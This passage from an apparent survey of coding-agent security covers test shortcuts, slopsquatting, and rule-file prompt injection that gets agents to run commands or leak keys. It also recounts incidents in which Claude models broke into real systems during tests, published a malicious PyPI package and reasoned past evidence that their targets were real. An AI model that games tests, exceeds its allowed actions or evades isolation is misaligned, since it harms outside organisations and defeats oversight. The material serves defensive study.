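The total pass rate fell, so an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked the better-behaved model lower. However, the team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to count them. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from the model using shortcuts the monitor doesn't detect, although the team regularly had a reviewing agent look for new ones.

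### Isolation and hidden tests

The simplest protection is to run the final tests where the agent can't reach them. Ghosh copied each program out after the agent's container had stopped and tested it in a new one. The agent's edits to the tests then have no effect, but a program that special-cases the test inputs can still pass.

Isolation also has to prevent agents from reading solutions and hidden tests. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that removed a solution from a project's change history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. Replaying the original shortcut failed, which suggested that the repair had worked, but one of seven new attempts found the copy. They therefore recommend running fresh agents after every repair.

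If the agent can't see the tests, it can't easily fit a program to them. Hiding the tests reduced violations in *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance, but the models could still write code that special-cased the tests.

Another option is to show the agent some tests and hold back the rest, as Gabor and colleagues did on 154 programming problems. Fourteen solutions from three agents passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three solutions from Claude Code passed every test, visible and hidden, using rules of thumb that don't solve the problem in general. The hidden tests came from the same suite as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

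### Testing the tests

Mutation testing can reveal such gaps before an agent exploits them. A tester puts deliberate mistakes into a correct program and checks whether the tests fail. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent during training when the tests it wrote caught faulty versions of a patch. Among the patches its tests accepted, the share that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%. More than half were still wrong, so passing an agent's own tests remains weak evidence that a patch is correct.

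If the tests catch all of 100 randomly generated mutants, we can say with 95% confidence that they would miss at most 3.0% of such mutants. The bound applies only to mutants generated in the same way, and real mistakes may be quite different.

New tests need checking too. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block wrong patches also failed on the correct fix. When a second model said that a test blocked its target patch, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that Rajan could check. Running each test on both the correct fix and the wrong patch shows whether it accepts the first and rejects the second. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

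Tests can still accept wrong programs after extensive repair. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but Sonnet 5.5 then found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to block untrusted arguments but rejected only the two that the tests tried.

Mutations can introduce security flaws as well as functional bugs. In the database lookup, a tester could replace the placeholder with code that joins the email into the query. If every test still passes, the suite misses the vulnerability, and training on its results would reward the safe and unsafe lookups equally.

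## Studies and incidents from tools in use

A developer has to install the libraries that a generated program uses before testing it, and a library can run its own code during installation. If the model invented a library's name, an attacker may have created a library under that name. The attacker's code then runs on the developer's computer before anyone has tested the program, and perhaps before anyone has read it.

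### Packages that do not exist

Python programmers get most of their packages (libraries of reusable code) from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers get theirs from one called npm. Anyone with an email address can publish a package under an unused name, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. This allows an attack called slopsquatting, in which the attacker asks code models thousands of ordinary programming questions, collects the names of nonexistent packages from their answers, and registers malicious packages under those names. A developer who later asks a similar question may get one of these names and install the malicious package.

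In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale how often models invent package names, using 576,000 pieces of code written by 16 models. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open models 21.7%. The overall rate was 19.7%, according to *PackMonitor* (2026), and the models invented 205,474 different names. Attackers need names that recur, and when the researchers asked the same question ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time and 39% only once, according to a Czech summary of the study, Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

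Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. The table gives the results after a correction in November.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
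| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on one measure and first on the other because it often returned no usable code, and a response without code can't name a package.

Churilov at first counted many correct imports as invented packages. For example, a Python program that reads YAML files contains the line `import yaml`, but the package that provides this module is named PyYAML. Removing these imports, along with names that no registry would accept and packages that did exist, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The 2024 figures probably contain some of the same errors, since Churilov had followed that study's method, so the uncorrected rates are the better comparison. These were between 4.6% and 6.1% for the five models, which is no good evidence that they do better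 than the commercial models of 2024. The open-weight DeepSeek model does far better than the open models of that time, but a single model is not enough to show that open models in general have improved.

The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 were less than 5% of the names but 42% of all mentions of invented names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with a fairly short list. Churilov estimates that the queries for the whole study cost about $1,160.

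Attackers could register only some of these names. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 16 shared npm names, while the other four sit under a prefix that belongs to an existing project. PyPI's security team said that 41 names on an earlier version of the list were available but did not say which, so nobody outside PyPI knows how many of the current 88 are available.

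### Evidence of abuse

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months from April 30, 2026, which made it possible to test whether attackers would use it. In that time, one of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. The comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to more than 10%. One of the newly registered packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. At least 23 other names suggested by the models had hosted malware that the registries later removed.

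Researchers have also registered package names invented by models to see who would install them. In an experiment published in March 2024, Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models repeatedly suggested instead of the real `huggingface_hub`. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. According to the security company Aikido, Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

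After a model invents a package name, people can spread it by copying files that contain it. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen claimed the npm name `react-codeshift` in January 2026, when it already appeared in 237 repositories. A model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name appeared mostly in skill files, which are reusable instructions for agents. People had copied and translated these files without checking that the package existed. Downloads began as soon as Eriksen published an empty package under that name.

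The evidence for deliberate attacks is weaker. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, a malware campaign uncovered in October 2025, as one of the first large campaigns in which researchers recognised slopsquatting. According to the developer site DZone, the malicious npm package `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026, even though npm had taken control of the name. The real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, and a person could shorten that name as easily as a model could. In both cases, the package names suggest how victims may have found the malware but don't prove that a model recommended it.

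A model can also install the wrong package without inventing its name. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that some websites' `llms.txt` files, which provide documentation for AI agents, pointed to package names that nobody owned. Researchers registered one, and within an hour a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had contacted their server. The agent followed the documentation correctly, so recalling package names more accurately would not have prevented this.

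*PackMonitor* aims to stop models from inventing package names by checking the names during generation, much as constrained decoding does. Any such check needs a list of real packages. If the list comes straight from the registry and an attacker has already registered an invented name, the check will approve the attacker's package.

### Editors that run commands

In the attacks on code suggestions, a developer could still read the code before it ran, but many editors now let an agent run commands while it works. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders could exploit this through rule files, which tell an agent how to work on a project and which developers often copy from public collections. The researchers added a malicious instruction to such a file and asked the editor to reorganise a project's code according to the file's rules. They adapted 314 such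 instructions from a public set of security tests, covering actions such as searching for passwords or creating user accounts.

Between 66.9% and 84.1% of the instructions succeeded in the automatic mode of Cursor, an AI code editor, depending on the project. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 69.1% succeeded in Cursor and 52.2% in GitHub Copilot on the same project, so the scaffold affects the success rate here too. The lowest rate was 41.1%, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

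Several choices in the experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers switched on automatic approval of commands in both editors and counted an attack as successful even if the agent ran only a relevant part of the command. In a manually checked sample, 89.6% of the successes carried out the whole action, which would put complete success in Cursor at very roughly 60% to 75%. The attacker's instructions were also in a rule file, which is supposed to contain instructions. Obeying them is a less obvious mistake than obeying a sentence hidden in a web page, although searching for passwords has nothing to do with reorganising code.

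The attack's success depended far more on the wording of the malicious instruction than on the wording of the developer's request. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, 15 to 19 succeeded however the developer phrased the task. When the researchers removed the heading "MANDATORY FIRST STEP" and kept only the explanation that the command was for debugging, none succeeded. A filter could block that heading, but an attacker can try other headings until one works.

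Code review comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. In one demonstration, a rule file contained instructions for Cursor to find all the API keys in a project (passwords that programs use for online services) and send them to an outside server. The agent wrote a search command and an upload command to do this. These commands need not leave any trace in the finished code, so a developer who reads every changed line might approve a good edit after the keys have been sent. The functional and security tests from the earlier experiments would also pass, because they check only the finished program.

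Blocking the terminal gives only limited protection. Liu and colleagues changed the instruction so that the agent would write the malicious command into a Python file, `main.py`, instead of running it. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the file contained code from the attack. That code would run without any request for approval when the developer next started the program, although the developer could read the file first.

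### Fetching the wrong repository

The attack by Liu and colleagues, tested on products from mid-2025, worked only if a developer had already imported the malicious file. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed that condition by combining prompt injection with invented names. A GitHub address contains an owner and a project name. Developers tend to remember only the project name and ask an agent to "clone librepods", so the model has to supply the owner. For recent popular projects, the models named the wrong owner in 92% of cases.

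An attacker can repeatedly ask a model for the address of a popular project, find the wrong address it gives most often, then register that address and put a malicious instruction there. A victim's agent then fetches the instruction on its own. The table shows some of the tests in which the attacker aimed to run code on the victim's computer. In OpenClaw, a general assistant, the agent fetched a skill file instead of a repository.

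| Tool | Model | Fetched the attacker's file | Ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

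With so few trials, the true rate behind "5 of 20" could be from about 9% to 49%. The test also used recent projects, and models are likely to know the owners of older ones. But the table shows that the attack has two separate steps and that a defence could stop either. An agent that searched GitHub for the project before cloning it would often find the right owner, and it wouldn't have to guess if the developer pasted the full address. Neither precaution would help against a malicious instruction in the genuine project.

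Users of general assistants may not be programmers and may never look at the code the assistant runs for them. Customers don't see the code either when a chatbot turns their question into a database query, runs it and shows only the answer. An attacker therefore doesn't need to hide a flaw in the code. Anyone who can get the model to write a query that deletes the subscribers' table can delete the table, unless the database blocks it. Developer review can't protect such a system because no developer sees the query before it runs, so the model's output deserves no more trust than text typed by a stranger.

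### Code from real conversations

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied code that ChatGPT users had asked for, whereas most of these experiments used requests written by researchers. It drew on a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, of which 82,843 contained code. About three quarters of these came from versions of GPT-3.5, so the results describe models that are now very old.

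The researchers searched the code with a static analyser, mostly for patterns known to be risky:

| What the code did | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a hash function | Conversations with a weak or misused method | About 20% |
| C or C++ code | Programs that call a function prone to memory errors | 14.85% |
| Searched text with a regular expression | Expressions that crafted input could slow to a halt | 29.4% |
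| Generated random numbers | Predictable numbers used for a security purpose | About 0.5% |

The paper reports a rate of 3.93% for SQL injection, but it also reports that 61 of 970 conversations matched a rule, which is 6.3%. Both figures are far below the rates in benchmarks built around past vulnerabilities. Lower rates are expected from more ordinary requests, but pattern matching also misses many flaws.

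Many of the matches are probably also harmless. The list of risky C functions includes `scanf`, which is dangerous when it reads text of unlimited length but safe when it reads a single number into a variable of the right type. A weak hash function is fine for spotting duplicate photographs but unacceptable for storing passwords. The researchers checked the random-number cases by hand for this reason, and only 17 remained out of 3,032 conversations. Checking the other categories by hand might have reduced their counts too.

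Khanmohammadi and colleagues also looked for invented modules. Of the 1,984 different Python modules in the conversations, 285 (14.4%) did not exist, and most of those appeared only once. This share is higher than Churilov's partly because it counts each name once, and real modules recur far more often than invented ones. They conclude that newer models invent fewer modules, but the share fell only for Python, to 47 of 403 (11.7%), and rose for JavaScript, from 3.5% to 6.5%. The newer models were also given only prompts that had led to vulnerable code, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

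In a further experiment, the researchers gave 1,126 of the real prompts to five newer models with various security reminders. The reminders only slightly changed the kinds of weakness in the code. The main score was the average severity of the weaknesses found. This can be misleading, because a reminder that removed nine minor flaws and left one serious one would raise the average.

### What a field study needs for comparison

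None of these rates shows whether ChatGPT made software less secure, because nobody knows what the same people would have written without it. Some would have copied an answer from a website, with or without the same flaw, and others would have given up. It is also unclear how much of the code anyone used. People whose conversations end up in a public collection may also differ from professional developers, who work on larger programs and have colleagues to review their code.

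Counting vulnerabilities in published software and tracing them to AI-written changes would avoid the problem of unused code, but the count would also rise with AI's share of new code. If that share grows from 20% to 60% and the code is as safe as before, the count triples. A useful comparison needs the rate of vulnerabilities per change for both AI and people, on similar tasks in the same projects. Even then, developers may give AI the easy tasks, which would make it look safer than it is, or skip the review of AI-written code, which would make it look worse. Attribution is also unreliable because developers can submit generated code under their own names.

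### Claude models on the real internet

Case reports can't give a rate either, but they can show that something is possible and how it happened. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which a model broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found them in July 2026 by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. A later search found a fourth. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had given the model access.

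In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the fictional company's files for employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name, which is essentially slopsquatting with the model as the attacker. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it first tried to get a phone number to sign up for one, and even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It then found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, before PyPI removed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database.

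Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to examine them. If 15 scanners install a new package within an hour, early download counts for a package like `react-codeshift` don't prove that agents or developers installed it by mistake.

### A mistaken belief or a convenient one

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had worked on the assumption that they were in a simulation. That explanation would set the incidents apart from every attack described so far, since no attacker altered the input. The misleading sentence was in the testers' prompt, and the testers thought it was true. Testing the model on reworded prompts would not have revealed the problem, because each version would have repeated the false statement.

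By September, Anthropic no longer fully accepted that explanation. Its researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that Mythos 5 had received, one output at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

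The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the signs, so its mistaken belief that the internet was simulated can't have been the whole cause. When one line stated outright that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

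A reminder to stay within the task also worked, but its effect weakened within a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Long-running coding agents may have the same weakness, since they can take hundreds of steps after reading their instructions. However, these replays started from a run that had already gone wrong.

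Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays.

These tests differed greatly from ordinary programming, because Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had switched off its product safeguards. Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in normal use, and it found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

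### Isolation and permissions

Prompt injections, backdoors, invented packages and mistaken beliefs are different faults inside the model, but they can produce the same command. Isolation and permission limits act on the command, so they work regardless of which fault produced it. An isolated agent runs in a container or virtual machine that has no network connection or can reach only a few approved addresses. Permission limits further restrict what the agent may do within that environment. For instance, a chatbot that answers questions about subscribers can use a database account that can only read one table. An attacker might still trick the chatbot into revealing that table, but could not use it to change or delete the data.

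Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Monitoring the model's reasoning would have failed in the worst case, the Mythos 5 run. When Anthropic tested such a monitor on that run, the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have stopped two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

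Isolation is harder for a coding agent that does useful work, because it often needs packages and documentation from the internet. Allowing access only to PyPI and GitHub blocks most of the web, but the malicious repositories that Spira and colleagues describe would be on GitHub. Stolen data can also leave through any allowed site that accepts uploads. A company can reduce the risk by keeping its own list of approved packages, or by refusing any package less than a few days old. Refusing new packages would have blocked the Mythos 5 package, which PyPI removed within an hour, but it wouldn't stop malware that goes unnoticed for months. Keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's container probably helps more than either measure, because the agent then can't leak them.

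Asking the user to approve each command is a weaker limit. Liu and colleagues note that developers often switch approval off to save time, and a person who has approved many harmless commands may not read the next one closely.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Isolation doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it only works if the model can't find a way out, which becomes less certain as models get better at hacking. Models are also sometimes tested without such isolation. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*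 (2026), and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

Anthropic's own incidents came from a configuration error that left the test environment connected to the outside, a much simpler fault than an unknown software flaw. The earliest of the first three incidents reported dates from April 2026, and a fourth dates from January. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner noticed the problem until July. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each test would probably have revealed the open connection in seconds.
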